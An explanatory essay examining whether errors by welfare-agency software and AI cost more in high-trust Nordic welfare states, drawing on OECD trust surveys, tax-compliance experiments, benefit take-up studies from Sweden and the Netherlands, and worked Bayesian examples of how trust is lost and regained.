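# Does AI failure cost more in high-trust welfare states?

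## What is a high-trust welfare state, and what can AI failure cost it?

A high-trust welfare state has broad tax-funded benefits and a population that trusts public institutions much more than is average for rich countries. The usual examples are the Nordic countries (Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden). Their agencies pay pensions, child benefit, sick pay and housing support to a large part of the population. They increasingly use software, some of it artificial intelligence (AI), to calculate payments, choose cases for checking and help caseworkers with files. Some of that software makes mistakes, and it is unclear whether a mistake does more harm where people trust the state or where they do not.

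Suppose software at a Copenhagen benefits agency matches a single mother to the wrong income record, and the agency writes to demand 20,000 kroner of housing support that she doesn't owe. Now suppose an agency makes the same mistake, for an equivalent sum, in a country where few people expect officials to be fair. Is more lost there or in Denmark?

High trust could make the same AI error more harmful in Copenhagen or less. The mother there had reported every change in her income without being checked, because she expected the agency to treat her fairly, and the error may give her a reason to stop. Her counterpart abroad expected little to begin with. But the mother in Copenhagen may also assume the agency made an honest mistake, call, and have it fixed within the week, while her counterpart sees no point in complaining and pays. Both accounts are plausible, but neither is evidence. Testing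 them requires being clear about what "trust" means, since the word covers several things that do not always occur together.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Institutional trust is people's expectation that public bodies will act competently, fairly and honestly without anyone watching them. Social trust is the belief that most other people can be trusted, and surveys measure it with a separate question. A country can have a lot of one and little of the other. In the United States, 55% of adults told the Pew Research Center in 2025 that most people can be trusted, but only 27% trusted the federal government in spring 2026, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies* (2026). Denmark also has a gap, with 75% of Danes trusting other people and 44% trusting the national government in a 2023 survey by the Organisation for Economic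 Co-operation and Development (OECD, 2024).

Trustworthiness is whether an institution deserves trust, whatever people believe about it, so opinion polls cannot determine it. The OECD describes its trust survey as a record of perceptions, to be used alongside indicators of how well public systems perform.

The two can differ in either direction. French law gives people a "right to error", which bars an agency from penalising an honest first mistake unless it can prove bad faith. Yet the OECD's *Day-to-day interactions with public institutions and their implications for trust* (2026) found that people in France are no more likely than people in Ireland or Iceland to expect an official to help them correct a mistake. In Japan and Korea, people who have recently used an administrative service think much better of the administration than people who have not, which suggests that it behaves better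 than its reputation implies. In Denmark, Finland and Norway, the two groups' views hardly differ, which the OECD interprets as a sign that people there get roughly the service they expect. That is mild evidence that Nordic trust is well founded, though satisfied users may not know of errors in their files.

The distinction affects how one counts a loss of trust. If a scandal reveals that an agency was careless all along, the fall in trust partly corrects a false belief, and people who now check the agency's letters are better off. If a sound agency makes one bad mistake and people conclude that it is untrustworthy, they lose trust that was worth having.

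### How much trust, and in whom?

The OECD Trust Survey is the best comparative source on institutional trust. Its third wave, published in June 2026, covers 33 member countries and five candidates for membership, with most interviews conducted between September and November 2025. Respondents rate their trust in each institution from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). The OECD counts answers from 6 to 10 as high or moderately high trust, 5 as neutral, and 0 to 4 as low or no trust. Most countries used online panels with quotas, so a difference of two or three percentage points between countries should not be treated as meaningful.

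On average 40% of people trust their national government and 43% have low or no trust in it. The OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) gives these shares with high or moderately high trust in 2025, in per cent:

| | National government | National civil service | Courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland | 59 | 68 | 65 |
| Norway | 57 | 50 | 76 |
| Australia | 51 | 60 | 58 |
| Finland | 50 | 69 | 75 |
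| Denmark | 44 | 43 | 77 |
| Sweden | 42 | 41 | 65 |
| **OECD average** | **40** | **46** | **54** |
| Netherlands | 39 | 47 | 70 |
| Greece | 24 | 24 | 39 |
| Slovak Republic | 23 | 33 | 32 |
| France | 22 | 51 | 45 |
| Bulgaria | 16 | 15 | 20 |

The table supports the Nordic countries' reputation for high trust, though only barely in places. Finland and Iceland are far above average on every measure. Denmark and Sweden are slightly above average on trust in the national government and slightly below it on trust in the civil service, but they stand out for trust in the courts and social trust. This matters for the debt letter because civil servants send it and courts make the final decision on whether it stands. A Dane with only moderate trust in the civil service may still be confident that a judge would correct a mistake.

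Australia and the Netherlands will also come up often, though neither is a typical Nordic-style high-trust welfare state. Australia scores above average in all three columns, but it targets its benefits narrowly, mostly through means tests. It belongs in the comparison because of Robodebt, the unlawful scheme that raised automated debts against benefit recipients. The Netherlands had the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as frauds. Whether it counts as "high-trust" depends on the institution, since 39% of Dutch people trust the national government, 47% the civil service and 70% the courts.

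The first column is also the least steady. Icelandic trust in the national government rose from 36% to 59% in two years. In the European Commission's *Standard Eurobarometer 105* (2026), 49% of Dutch people said they "tend to trust" their government in spring 2026, up 25 points in about half a year. Dutch trust in the national parliament rose by 16 points over the same months, while trust in the European Union fell by one. People were probably answering about the politicians of the day, since Dutch benefit offices are unlikely to have improved that much over one winter. Differences by party support this explanation. Across the OECD, 54% of those who voted for a governing party trust the national government, against 28% of those who did not, according to the OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026). Trust in the civil service also differs between these groups, but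 by a smaller 15 points.

Trust rankings also depend on the question format. Finland leads Denmark by 50 to 44 on the OECD's scale, but Denmark leads by 59 to 42 on Eurobarometer, where respondents choose between "tend to trust" and "tend not to trust". Timing may explain some of the reversal, but comparing trust in government between countries requires using the same question in both.

Measures of social trust have similar problems. Surveys usually ask people to choose between "most people can be trusted" and "most people can't be trusted" (Pew Research Center, 2025). Our World in Data (2024) puts the trusting share at over 60% in the Nordic countries and around 26% in France and Italy, but the Pew Research Center's *Views of other people and views about political reform* puts it at 44% in France and 43% in Italy. The Nordic lead is probably real, but its size is uncertain. In Verian's *Trust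 in Society* (2026), a poll of four Nordic countries, between 79% and 86% said they trust their fellow human beings in everyday life, but between 65% and 79% said social trust in their country had weakened over the past few years.

Trust also varies within countries. Across the OECD, 35% of people who worry about their finances trust the national government, compared with 53% of those who do not, and trust is 14 points lower among people who belong to a group facing discrimination than among others. Benefit agencies presumably write to many people in these two groups, so the mother in Copenhagen may well trust the state less than the average Dane does.

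The OECD asks two questions about benefits that are closer to her situation. The first is whether officials would treat an application from your household fairly. On average 53% think it likely, compared with 75% in Finland and an average of 35% in the five candidate countries (Brazil, Bulgaria, Croatia, Peru and Romania). The second is whether officials would help you correct an honest mistake on a form or penalise you for it. On average 39% expect help and 42% do not, and the share expecting help is not much above half in any member country. So even where trust is high, many people don't expect help with an honest mistake. The same survey has new questions on government use of AI, and people are more hopeful about better services than about safeguards (OECD, 2026).

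### Three kinds of system

Much of what people call "AI failure" involves no machine learning. Welfare agencies use three kinds of system, which fail in different ways.

Fixed-rule automation is the oldest kind. Programmers translate a law or an office policy into conditions, and the software applies them to every record. For example, if registered income exceeds declared income, the software calculates the difference and issues a debt. A decision is automated when nobody judges the individual case. Suppose an employer pays wages on the last working day of the month, and a holiday pushes one payment into the next month. That month's record now holds two wages. A rule based only on monthly totals will treat the worker as if her income had doubled, and will do the same to everyone else on the payroll. The software has worked as its designers specified. The fault is in the rule, or in the law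 behind it, and it recurs wherever the condition is met. Most of the famous welfare failures were caused more by fixed rules and harsh law than by machine learning.

Risk scoring means ranking people by their estimated chance of error or fraud to choose whom to investigate. To build a learned model, developers label past investigations by whether they found fraud, and an algorithm finds the combinations of traits associated with it. The model then scores each current recipient, and the agency investigates everyone above a threshold. Because nobody wrote a rule for whom to suspect, a wrongly chosen person may find it hard to learn why they were chosen. If past investigators concentrated on immigrants or single parents, the training data will contain more detected fraud in those groups, and the model can reproduce that focus. A score is supposed only to open an inquiry, but some agencies have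 used it for more than that.

Generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, produces text. A caseworker may use it to summarise a long file, look up a rule or draft a letter. Its typical errors are invented or missing details in fluent prose, such as a summary that leaves out a doctor's note. The caseworker still signs the decision, so catching these errors depends on human review. This means that a person examines the result and has both the power and the time to change it, and a caseworker who clears eighty summaries a day doesn't have enough time.

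### Why most flags can be wrong

Risk scoring also has an arithmetical problem that would remain even with unbiased data. Suppose a benefit has 1,000,000 recipients, 1% of whom commit fraud. A seemingly decent model catches 80% of the frauds and wrongly flags 5% of the honest recipients.

The model flags 8,000 of the 10,000 frauds. It also flags 5% of the 990,000 honest recipients, which is 49,500 people. These 49,500 are false positives, meaning people flagged as frauds or debtors who are neither. Of the 57,500 people on the investigators' list, 8,000, or about 14%, are frauds.

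In general, if p is the share of frauds among recipients, s the share of frauds that the model catches, and f the share of honest people that it flags, then

share of flags that are right = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

Because so many recipients are honest, false flags, (1 − p)f, far outnumber correct ones, ps, unless f is very small. Catching every fraud would raise the share of correct flags only from 14% to 17%. Halving the false flags instead, to 2.5% of honest recipients, would raise it to 24%. For even half the flags to be correct, the model could wrongly flag no more than about 0.8% of honest recipients.

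Suppose that people in trusting countries cheat less, so that the share of frauds, p, is 0.5% instead of 1%. The same model now flags 4,000 frauds and 49,750 honest people, so only 7% of its flags are right. Other things equal, an agency that imports a fraud model from a country with more fraud will flag more innocent people for each fraud it finds.

How much this matters depends on what the agency does after a flag. If a caseworker reads the file and closes it, an honest recipient may never know they were flagged. But at an hour per file, reviewing 57,500 files would take about 36 caseworkers a year. An agency that bought the software to save on staff will be somewhat tempted to treat the flag as a finding, stop the payment and wait for people to object.

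### What failure costs

Failure cost is everything that an erroneous system costs, and it has three parts.

The most direct harm is to people. It includes money wrongly taken or withheld and the consequences, such as unpaid rent, a loan at a bad rate, months of worry, and hours spent proving one's innocence. The same error can affect two people very differently, depending on their savings and how much of their income comes from the state.

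Correcting the errors adds to the cost. Somebody has to find the affected cases, recalculate them, refund the money, pay compensation, and answer to courts and inquiries. How much work this takes depends on the kind of system. If a rule was faulty, the agency can search for every record that met its condition. Errors in AI-written summaries share no such condition, so staff may have to reread the files one by one.

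The last part of the cost comes from lost trust, which also affects people who never received a letter. Voluntary compliance may fall as some people who read about the scandal become less willing to obey tax and benefit rules without force or checks. Take-up, the share of entitled people who claim a benefit, may also fall as others stop claiming what the law allows them. These changes in behaviour are costs, but a lower trust score in next year's survey is not itself one. Much of the cost will show up later and in other agencies' budgets, so the office that bought the software has little reason to count it.

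These parts need not rise and fall together. If people trust the courts, more of them may appeal, which would raise the cost of correction but shorten the harm. The agency may never have to correct anything if people expect nothing from an appeal, and its accounts will then look better.

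## What does a welfare state gain from being trusted?

People who lose trust in an agency might under-report income to the tax authority, hide that a partner has moved in, stop claiming benefits, object when public bodies link their registers, phone the agency instead of using its website, or vote for parties that want to spend less. Trust could therefore save money in many ways, but how much it saves depends on how many people would behave well without it. In Danish income tax, the best-studied case, nearly everyone with an ordinary payslip would comply anyway. Trust probably matters more when people have to report facts that no register holds, or decide whether to claim benefits at all, but there is less evidence on this.

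### Trust and power as routes to compliance

The standard account of trust and tax is the "slippery slope" model, set out by Kirchler, Hoelzl and Wahl (2008) in *Enforced versus voluntary tax compliance*. In this model, people may pay tax because they think evasion is too risky or because they feel obliged to pay, so compliance depends on both the tax authority's power and trust in it. Power is how well taxpayers think the authority can detect and punish evasion. Trust is their belief that the authority is benevolent and works for the common good. This is slightly narrower than institutional trust, which also includes competence.

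If a tax authority has little power and people have little trust in it, they evade what they can. More power produces enforced compliance and more trust produces voluntary compliance, both with diminishing returns. Either can secure compliance without the other. Trust matters most when power is weak, and if the authority had complete power, a change in trust would not change how much it collected.

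The model predicts that a plumber who takes some jobs in cash will declare less income after losing faith in the state. It also predicts that a nurse who loses faith will keep paying, because her hospital reports her salary to the tax authority and she has no way to stop.

The "slope" in the name refers to what can happen once trust starts to fall. Taxpayers start to see a routine audit as an accusation and feel entitled to hide more. The authority then audits them harder, which they take as proof that it treats them unfairly. Kirchler and colleagues add that fines for honest mistakes under unclear law can have the same effect, and a false debt letter presumably can too. They also assume that trust is harder to gain than to lose, which needs separate evidence.

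Most tests of the model rely on what people say they would do. *Trust and power as determinants of tax compliance across 44 nations* (Batrancea, Nichita, Olsen and others, 2019) is the largest, with 14,509 people responding to scenarios. Trust and power each raised the intention to comply. Trusted authorities got the most voluntary compliance and powerful ones the most enforced compliance. The combined effect of trust and power was smaller than the sum of their separate effects, as you would expect if each can partly replace the other. *Trust, Power, and Tax Compliance*, a survey of 476 self-employed taxpayers, also supports the model's main assumptions. But people give up no money by saying they would pay an imaginary tax, so these results are good evidence of the effect's direction but poor evidence of its size in kroner.

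*Political Alignment, Attitudes toward Government, and Tax Evasion* (Cullen, Turner and Washington, 2021) uses American tax records to study what happens when a presidential election changes the party in power. Counties that lean heavily towards the winning party become aligned with the government, and counties that lean heavily the other way stop being aligned. When their county was aligned, taxpayers reported more of the kinds of income that are easy to hide and made fewer suspect claims for the earned income tax credit, a payment to low-paid workers. Fewer audits found that they owed more tax. Because the same election moves different counties in opposite directions, this is much closer to causal evidence than a correlation between trust and honesty would be. However, the elections changed people's view of the government of the day, which is the least steady kind of trust, and the effect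 may also come partly from approval of how the new president would spend the money.

### The Danish audit experiment

Denmark seems an ideal case for the trust argument because it has high taxes, high social trust and little tax evasion. In *Unwilling or unable to cheat*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) tested whether goodwill explains the low evasion. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers and did not audit the rest. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

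The audits showed how much people had hidden, and the researchers split the results by who had reported the income. Employers, banks and other third parties report most Danish income directly to the tax authority. Evasion was close to zero on that income but substantial on income that taxpayers reported themselves (0.3% and 37% in the study's 2010 working version). That version also put the third-party share at 95% of all income, which makes the overall evasion rate about 2%.

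The second year's results fit the same explanation. Past audits and threatening letters led people to declare more self-reported income, but had no effect on third-party-reported income, almost all of which was already being declared.

Danes hide 37% of the income that nobody else reports to the tax authority, which is a serious problem for the claim that they are honest because they trust the state. If trust were the main reason, they should be honest about this income too. The result doesn't refute the slippery slope model. Third-party reporting gives the authority close to complete power over wages and bank interest, and the model predicts that trust hardly matters under those conditions. But the result means that a scandal at a Danish agency can put only a small part of the income tax at risk. Self-reported income is about 5% of the total, and the part that people still declare is roughly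 3% of all income. Even if they all stopped declaring it, the rest of the tax base would stay where it is as long as employers and banks kept reporting.

### What goodwill still does

Some people pay taxes even when nobody is checking. The clearest evidence comes from a local church tax in Bavaria, which Protestant church members owe by law but which the church had never enforced. Members assess their own income and owe between 5 and 100 euros a year. *Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance* (Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues, 2014) compared their payments with government tax records and found that about 20% paid at least what they owed. Most of the rest paid nothing. Letters announcing possible audits raised payments among the evaders but made no significant difference to people who had been paying in full. Many members paid exactly the amount due, which suggests they were motivated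 more by a duty to obey the law than by generosity.

The 20% figure involves small sums and a church rather than a state, so it doesn't estimate how many Danes would pay without enforcement. It does show that some people comply voluntarily, and that a system relying on voluntary compliance alone would collect from a minority.

Appeals to conscience can also work for a while. In *You've got mail*, Bott, Cappelen and colleagues (2019) varied the letters that the Norwegian tax authorities sent to more than 15,000 people who had probably misreported foreign income. Some letters contained a moral appeal and others a sentence that made detection seem more likely. According to the paper's 2017 version, either addition almost doubled the average foreign income reported. Only the detection warning had a lasting effect.

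Trust may do more for tax collection indirectly. Voters who suspected the state of misusing the data might not have accepted the laws that require employers and banks to report. Kirchler and colleagues make the related argument that trust can add to an authority's power, because citizens help it. An indirect effect is plausible, but the Danish experiment cannot test it, since everybody in the sample lived under the same reporting laws.

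### Facts that no register holds

Benefit agencies depend on people's honesty more than income tax authorities do, because they need to know things that no employer can report. A register can show what the mother in Copenhagen earned last month, but not whether her child had a fever on Tuesday.

Sweden's benefit for parents who stay home with a sick child is a good test of honesty in a Nordic state. *Excess use of Temporary Parental Benefit* (2007), which used a randomised experiment from spring 2006, put excess use at 22.5% of the benefit's cost. The share was 19% for women and 28% for men. Some of this may be honest error, but it is far from what would be expected if people reported truthfully because they trusted the state.

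Checking is an imperfect substitute for honesty here. In another Swedish experiment, researchers told randomly chosen parents that the agency would monitor their use of the benefit more closely. *Substitution between temporary parental leave and sickness absence* reports that these parents used it less but took 4.9% more short-term sick leave, which offset about 43% of the fall. The agency's figures for the benefit alone would therefore overstate the savings considerably. If trust did make parents more honest, it would be worth more here than in wage taxation, because monitoring shifts some claims to sick leave instead of preventing them.

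### Linked registers and self-service

Linking registers lets an agency use facts that another body already holds, so it depends less on people remembering to report them. An agency without current data makes mistakes even when everyone is honest. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Out-of-date income details in SGI decisions* (2026) examined the income figure that determines sickness and parental benefits. Many decisions used old information, which made benefits too low in around 40,000 cases a year.

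The Netherlands has a rare count of the benefit repayments that data sharing can prevent. Dutch childcare allowance has a work requirement, and if one partner is later found not to have met it, the agency that pays the allowance must reclaim all of it. The average repayment in these cases was €6,772 in 2024. The agency now uses data from other public bodies to warn parents early. Eerenberg (2026), the state secretary for finance, gave the 2024 results in answers to parliament. The agency warned about 1,000 parents that they seemed not to meet the requirement, and about 2,700 that they seemed not to belong to an exempt group, such as students. In the first group, 17% changed their details, which prevented a repayment for 32% of those who did. In the second group, 32% changed their details, which prevented a repayment for 44% of those who did. These percentages imply about 430 prevented repayments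 from 3,700 warnings.

That is a gain from linked data, but not yet from trust. A Danish employee cannot opt out of her employer's report, and where the law works like this, her willingness hardly matters. Trust would matter when parliament decides which data agencies may link, and when somebody who receives a warning decides whether to answer it. Most of the Dutch parents changed nothing. Some may have feared the agency, while others may have overlooked the message or not understood it.

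Digital self-service depends more obviously on applicants' trust. According to *Aanvragen van Toeslagen*, by the Dutch inspectorate for taxes, allowances and customs, six million households receive allowances, and the agency responsible for them expects to pay out more than €22 billion in 2026. People apply on a website and estimate their income for the year ahead. The agency quickly pays an advance, then settles the exact amount after the tax assessment. This saves staff time because applicants enter the data themselves, but it also makes them responsible for estimating correctly. Someone with irregular income who expects the agency to be harsh has a good reason to wait until the year is over, or not to apply.

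### Willingness to pay for the system

People may also support higher taxes if they expect the state to spend them well. *The Widening Gap in Tax Attitudes* (2026) found in survey data that people who trusted the government more accepted higher tax rates. After allowing for income, age and education, each extra point of trust went with an accepted rate about 0.7 percentage points higher before COVID-19 and about 1.4 points higher afterwards. This is a correlation, and people who like public spending may trust governments more for that reason. The mean accepted rate also fell from 13.2% to 10.2% between the two periods while mean trust barely moved, which suggests that trust is not the only influence on the rates people accept.

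*Optimal Taxation under Imperfect Trust* (2025) gives the argument a mathematical form. Let θ be the probability that tax revenue actually becomes a public good that people value. In a simplified version, let v be the value to the public of a krone well spent, and c the full cost of raising it, including the work and trade that the tax discourages. Raising the tax is worthwhile only if

θv > c.

If v is 1.5 and c is 1.2, then θ must be above 0.8. The paper's own threshold also depends on the size of the tax base. When trust is below that threshold, any tax that distorts behaviour lowers expected welfare, so it would be better to improve audits and make spending more transparent than to raise taxes.

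The model's θ, labelled trust, is the probability that the money is well spent, which is closer to trustworthiness. If people believe that θ is 0.9 when it is 0.6, their trust makes a bad tax easier to pass. The model also leaves out evasion, so its results cannot be added to the compliance evidence to get a total value for trust.

### Do people stop claiming?

The harm that matters most to claimants is lower take-up, and Swedish evidence shows that merely being checked can reduce it. The insurer checks applications for the sick-child benefit at random, so the parents it checks should otherwise resemble the rest. *Self‐screening Effects of Monitoring* (Häkkinen Skans and Johansson, 2018) found that checked parents were less likely to apply again in the near future. This is causal evidence that checks deter applications, but whether that is a loss depends on who was deterred. Given the amount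 of excess use, some of these parents had probably been claiming too freely and became more careful. Others may have been fully entitled and decided that the benefit wasn't worth the trouble.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, with its false accusations of fraud, should be a harder test. Verberk, Hofland and colleagues (2025), in *Onbenut recht*, a study for the official economic research institute CPB, used administrative data to estimate how many entitled people did not claim three other allowances:

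| Allowance | Not claiming, earlier year | Not claiming, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Rent allowance | 10% (2018) | 12% |
| Health care allowance | almost 11% (2018) | just over 12% |
| Child budget | almost 15% (2016) | 8.5% |

Two of the three shares rose slightly and the third fell by a lot. All three should have risen if the scandal had frightened people away from allowances in general. Another likely cause of the rise for rent allowance is that the government relaxed the income limits in 2020. This brought in households entitled to small amounts, which people claim less often. The typical amount that non-claimants missed fell from €108 to €77 a month. The fall for the child budget may be partly due to an official repair operation that began in 2018. Verberk and colleagues did not study why people don't claim, so fear could have affected any of these numbers.

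That study does not cover childcare allowance, the benefit at the centre of the scandal. Eerenberg gives an official estimate that 3.4% of entitled people do not use it. *Vergeten toeslagen en regelingen* (2016), a survey by the consumer programme Kassa, de Bond voor Belastingbetalers and Bokkz from before the scandal became widely known, put the figure at 5.6%. The methods differ, so the lower official figure may not reflect an improvement. The same survey put non-take-up of rent allowance at 14%, while CPB's estimate from administrative data for 2014 to 2016 was 10%. If the survey overstated non-take-up of childcare allowance in the same proportion, the true figure in 2016 was about 4%, and little has changed since.

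National rates could easily miss victims who stopped claiming benefits. VU Amsterdam's *Restoring public trust in the Dutch Tax Administration* estimates that 26,000 parents were wrongly accused. About 5.6 million people were entitled to health care allowance in 2021, so if all 26,000 had stopped claiming it, the share of entitled people not claiming it would have risen by only about half a percentage point. National rates are better suited to detecting a wider loss of confidence among people who had only read about the scandal, and they show no clear sign of one up to 2021.

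Eerenberg accepts that some parents don't apply for childcare support because they are afraid of having to repay it, but attributes this to the system of advance payments. The government plans to fund childcare providers directly so that parents can no longer run up such debts. This explanation has some merit, since a parent can fully trust the agency's honesty and still not want to owe it €6,772. CPB's *Gebruik (en niet-gebruik) van toeslagen in Nederland* (2019) had already studied uncertainty about annual income as a cause of repayments and of people not claiming benefits, using data from 2011 to 2016.

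Once people stop claiming benefits, they may stay away for years. Verberk and colleagues found that people who did not claim in one year often did not claim in the next, and that the longer they went without claiming, the less likely they were to start again. Tenants who went four years without claiming typically missed out on about €150 a month. If a scandal does make people afraid to claim, that fear could therefore outlast the news about it, and the agency would record the unclaimed benefits as lower spending.

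### Does contact with an agency change political trust?

Bad service and low trust go together. *Trust and satisfaction insights*, from the Australian Public Service Commission (APSC), reports that people whose trust in public services had fallen over the past year often gave poor service as the reason. One woman had waited three months without income for a decision on her claim, and the wait may have destroyed her trust.

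The same survey shows why one cannot generalise from such accounts. It found that 75% of people satisfied with their lives trusted public services, compared with 40% of dissatisfied people. The share was 80% among people who trusted others and 42% among those who did not. People who are generally unhappy or suspicious may rate an agency badly and distrust the government without either opinion causing the other. Benefit claimants also tend to have less money and more worries than other people, so anyone who simply compared claimants with everyone else would mistake some effects of poverty for effects of the agency.

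de Blok and Van Der Meer, in *What You Get is What You Give*, have a design that avoids much of this problem. They link Dutch survey answers to official registers and compare people just on either side of a benefit's eligibility limit, such as those just under and just over 18, or those with incomes slightly above and below the cut-off. The two groups should be alike in most other ways, so a jump in political trust at the limit would be evidence that the benefit caused it. Their hypothesis is that people judge the government partly by their own finances.

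Even a clear jump would show only how receiving money affects trust. But the mother in Copenhagen is complaining that the agency is wrongly asking her to repay housing support she is entitled to. Sweden's random checks come closer to her case, because they vary how an agency treats people who have all applied for the same benefit. Researchers could ask the checked and unchecked parents about trust, and match them to turnout records to see whether some had also stopped voting. If so, some of the people who know most about how the agency behaves would no longer be taking part in elections.

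## Is trust lost faster than it is gained, and does high trust soften the blow?

The slippery slope model of tax compliance and the argument that an AI error does more harm in Denmark than elsewhere both assume that trust is harder to gain than to lose. If an agency could win back its reputation in a month, it would have little to fear from losing it. In many tests of single events, bad events lowered trust more than comparable good events raised it. This pattern, called trust asymmetry, need not come from a psychological bias. There is weaker evidence on the separate question of whether people with high trust lose more of it than others do. That seems to depend on whether they read about a failure or suffer it themselves.

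### Slovic's nuclear plant

The standard evidence comes from *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993). Slovic and colleagues gave participants 45 pieces of news about the managers of a nuclear power plant. Some of the news was good, such as that the plant kept good records of its operations and fuel shipments, and some was bad, such as that its record-keeping was poor. Participants marked whether each item would raise or lower their trust in the managers, and by how much. The plant was fictitious, and participants rated each event as though it were the only one, according to the public record of the data, *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (Slovic, 1998).

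Bad news moved trust more than good news did. The 1993 paper gave only the share of people who chose the most extreme answers, which might have exaggerated the difference. *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) reports a re-analysis that uses every answer. On a scale from −7 to +7, the average bad item lowered trust by 4.73 points and the average good item raised it by 3.07. Bad news therefore weighed about one and a half times as much as good news, which is a clear difference but much smaller than the popular idea that a single mistake wipes out trust would suggest.

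The effects of individual news items also varied widely around the averages. News that staff had falsified records or been drunk on the job damaged trust most, while a failure to give to local charities did very little damage. A serious accident that the staff brought under control was also among the least damaging items. The good news that raised trust most was that a local board had the authority to close the plant. A year without problems ranked near the bottom of the good news, well below five years without problems.

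This result calls for caution because participants were predicting their own reactions to imaginary news, which people may do badly. The definition also requires the good and bad events to be comparable. Good and poor record-keeping are a fair pair, but it is hard to think of a good event as big as falsifying records. If the bad events were bigger than the good ones, some of the asymmetry came from the choice of events.

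### Why bad news might weigh more

Slovic's main explanation was negativity bias, a general tendency to notice bad information more and give it more weight. Psychologists have found this tendency in attention, learning and decisions under uncertainty, so it probably plays some part in trust too. But if it were the whole explanation, bad news should outweigh good news for every institution.

Trust is not always lost faster than it is gained. Eiser and White describe an experiment with six good and six bad events, presented to some participants as news about the nuclear industry and to others as news about the pharmaceutical industry. Bad news had the larger effect on trust in the nuclear industry, but good news had the larger effect on trust in the pharmaceutical industry, which participants viewed less negatively. Similarly, in experiments on food additives, negative information about colourings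 had more effect than positive information when participants already disliked them, but positive information tended to have more effect when it concerned vitamins. Some of the asymmetry Slovic found between bad and good news was probably due to his choice of an unpopular industry.

Another explanation is that bad news tends to be more informative. A policy governs many occasions and an event only one, so a policy should reveal more about the people in charge. Eiser and White report an experiment that varied this deliberately, using events and policies at a nuclear plant. The figures show how far each kind of news moved trust, in either direction, on a scale with a maximum of 3:

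| | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 1.69 | 1.68 |
| Single event | 0.83 | 1.55 |

The asymmetry is large for single events but disappears for policies. It also appeared for single events in the pharmaceutical industry, so dislike of nuclear power cannot fully explain it. Slovic had anticipated something like this. Bad events tend to be clear incidents, such as an accident or a lie, while good performance doesn't happen at any obvious moment. A benefits agency's wrong demand for 20,000 kroner is an event, but nobody would use that word for the million correct payments it makes on the first of the month, even though they are valuable.

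Evidence from direct contact with officials is more mixed than evidence from the experiments. Australian adults who answered two rounds of a national survey on policing thought the police less effective after a bad encounter, but no more effective after a good one. Good and bad encounters affected trust in the fairness of the police about equally, and a good encounter raised people's sense of a duty to obey the police more than a bad one lowered it. These people were judging real treatment by a public body, so their answers are more relevant to benefit agencies than experimental ratings of a hypothetical power plant. They also suggest that trust asymmetry is weaker for fairness than for competence.

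### How asymmetry can arise without bias

The last explanation is that visible failures are rare, and rare events can be very informative. The following example makes this precise, using illustrative numbers.

Suppose that an agency is either careful or careless. A careful agency has a 2% chance of a scandal in any year and a careless one has a 20% chance. Nobody outside can see which kind they are dealing with, so people start with some degree of belief that the agency is careful and revise it by Bayes' rule:

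odds after = odds before × (chance of the news if careful ÷ chance of the news if careless).

Someone who is 95% sure that the agency is careful has odds of 19 to 1. A scandal is a tenth as likely under a careful agency (0.02 ÷ 0.20 = 0.1), so the odds fall to 1.9 to 1, which is a belief of 0.66. The same calculation for three people gives:

| Belief before | Belief after one scandal | Fall |
|---|---|---|
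| 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.26 |

If the year passes quietly instead, the middle person's belief rises only from 0.76 to about 0.795. A careful agency has a 98% chance of a quiet year and a careless one has an 80% chance, so a quiet year is only 1.225 times as likely under a careful agency. One scandal lowers the person's belief about fifteen times as much as one quiet year raises it. Undoing the scandal takes a little over 11 quiet years (the solution to 1.225ⁿ = 10).

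Trust in this example falls fast and recovers slowly even though people have no negativity bias and revise their beliefs exactly as the evidence warrants. The example also fits the low rank that Slovic's participants gave to a single year without problems.

Trust need not decline over time, however, because the large falls are rare. The person at 0.76 should expect a scandal with a probability of about 6%, and a 6% chance of losing 0.52 balances a 94% chance of gaining 0.035. On average, the person's trust stays the same. This answers Eiser and White's question of why trust has not become extinct if it is so easy to destroy.

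With these numbers, trust falls most for someone who starts at 0.76. A person at 0.95 has so much evidence of carefulness that one scandal cannot outweigh it, and a person at 0.30 has little trust to lose. But high trust protects people much less from a second scandal. The person who started at 0.95 is at 0.66 after the first scandal and drops to 0.16 after the second, a fall of 0.50.

The same arithmetic can compare two countries. Suppose that in a trusting country, 60% of people start at 0.95, 30% at 0.76 and 10% at 0.30, while in a wary country, 10% start at 0.95, 30% at 0.76 and 60% at 0.30. One scandal lowers average belief from 0.83 to 0.47 in the trusting country and from 0.50 to 0.16 in the wary one. The falls are nearly equal, at 0.36 and 0.34. If people in both countries understood the news in the same way, there would be no strong reason to expect a scandal to destroy much more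 trust in a trusting country such as Denmark than in a wary one such as Bulgaria.

A loss of trust also does no practical harm until it changes what someone does. Suppose the mother in Copenhagen would stop reporting changes in her income if she thought the agency was probably careless. She keeps reporting if the scandal lowers her probability that the agency is careful from 0.95 to 0.66, but stops if it falls from 0.76 to 0.24. Someone at 0.30 before the scandal would already have stopped reporting.

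### The case for a cushion

People in the example accept the news and weigh it evenly. According to the cushion account, real people interpret news in line with what they already believe, so those with high trust discount bad reports. They may decide that a journalist exaggerated or that the case was an exception. Discounting can be rational, because someone with good grounds for trusting an agency also has some grounds for doubting a report against it.

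Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002) tested this in two surveys about the nuclear power and food supply industries, reported in *New Information and Social Trust*. By "social trust" they mean trust in those who manage a hazard, which is closer to institutional trust than to trust in other people. After both good and bad news, people who had initially distrusted the industry still trusted it less than those who had initially trusted it.

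Persistence is weaker evidence for a cushion than it may seem, because people who start with more trust can lose more and still end higher. In the worked example, the person who starts at 0.95 falls to 0.66, losing slightly more than the person who falls from 0.30 to 0.04. The nuclear survey gives a better reason to believe in a cushion. In it, distrustful people judged bad news to be more informative than trusting people did. If trusting people think that bad news reveals less, it should lower their trust less.

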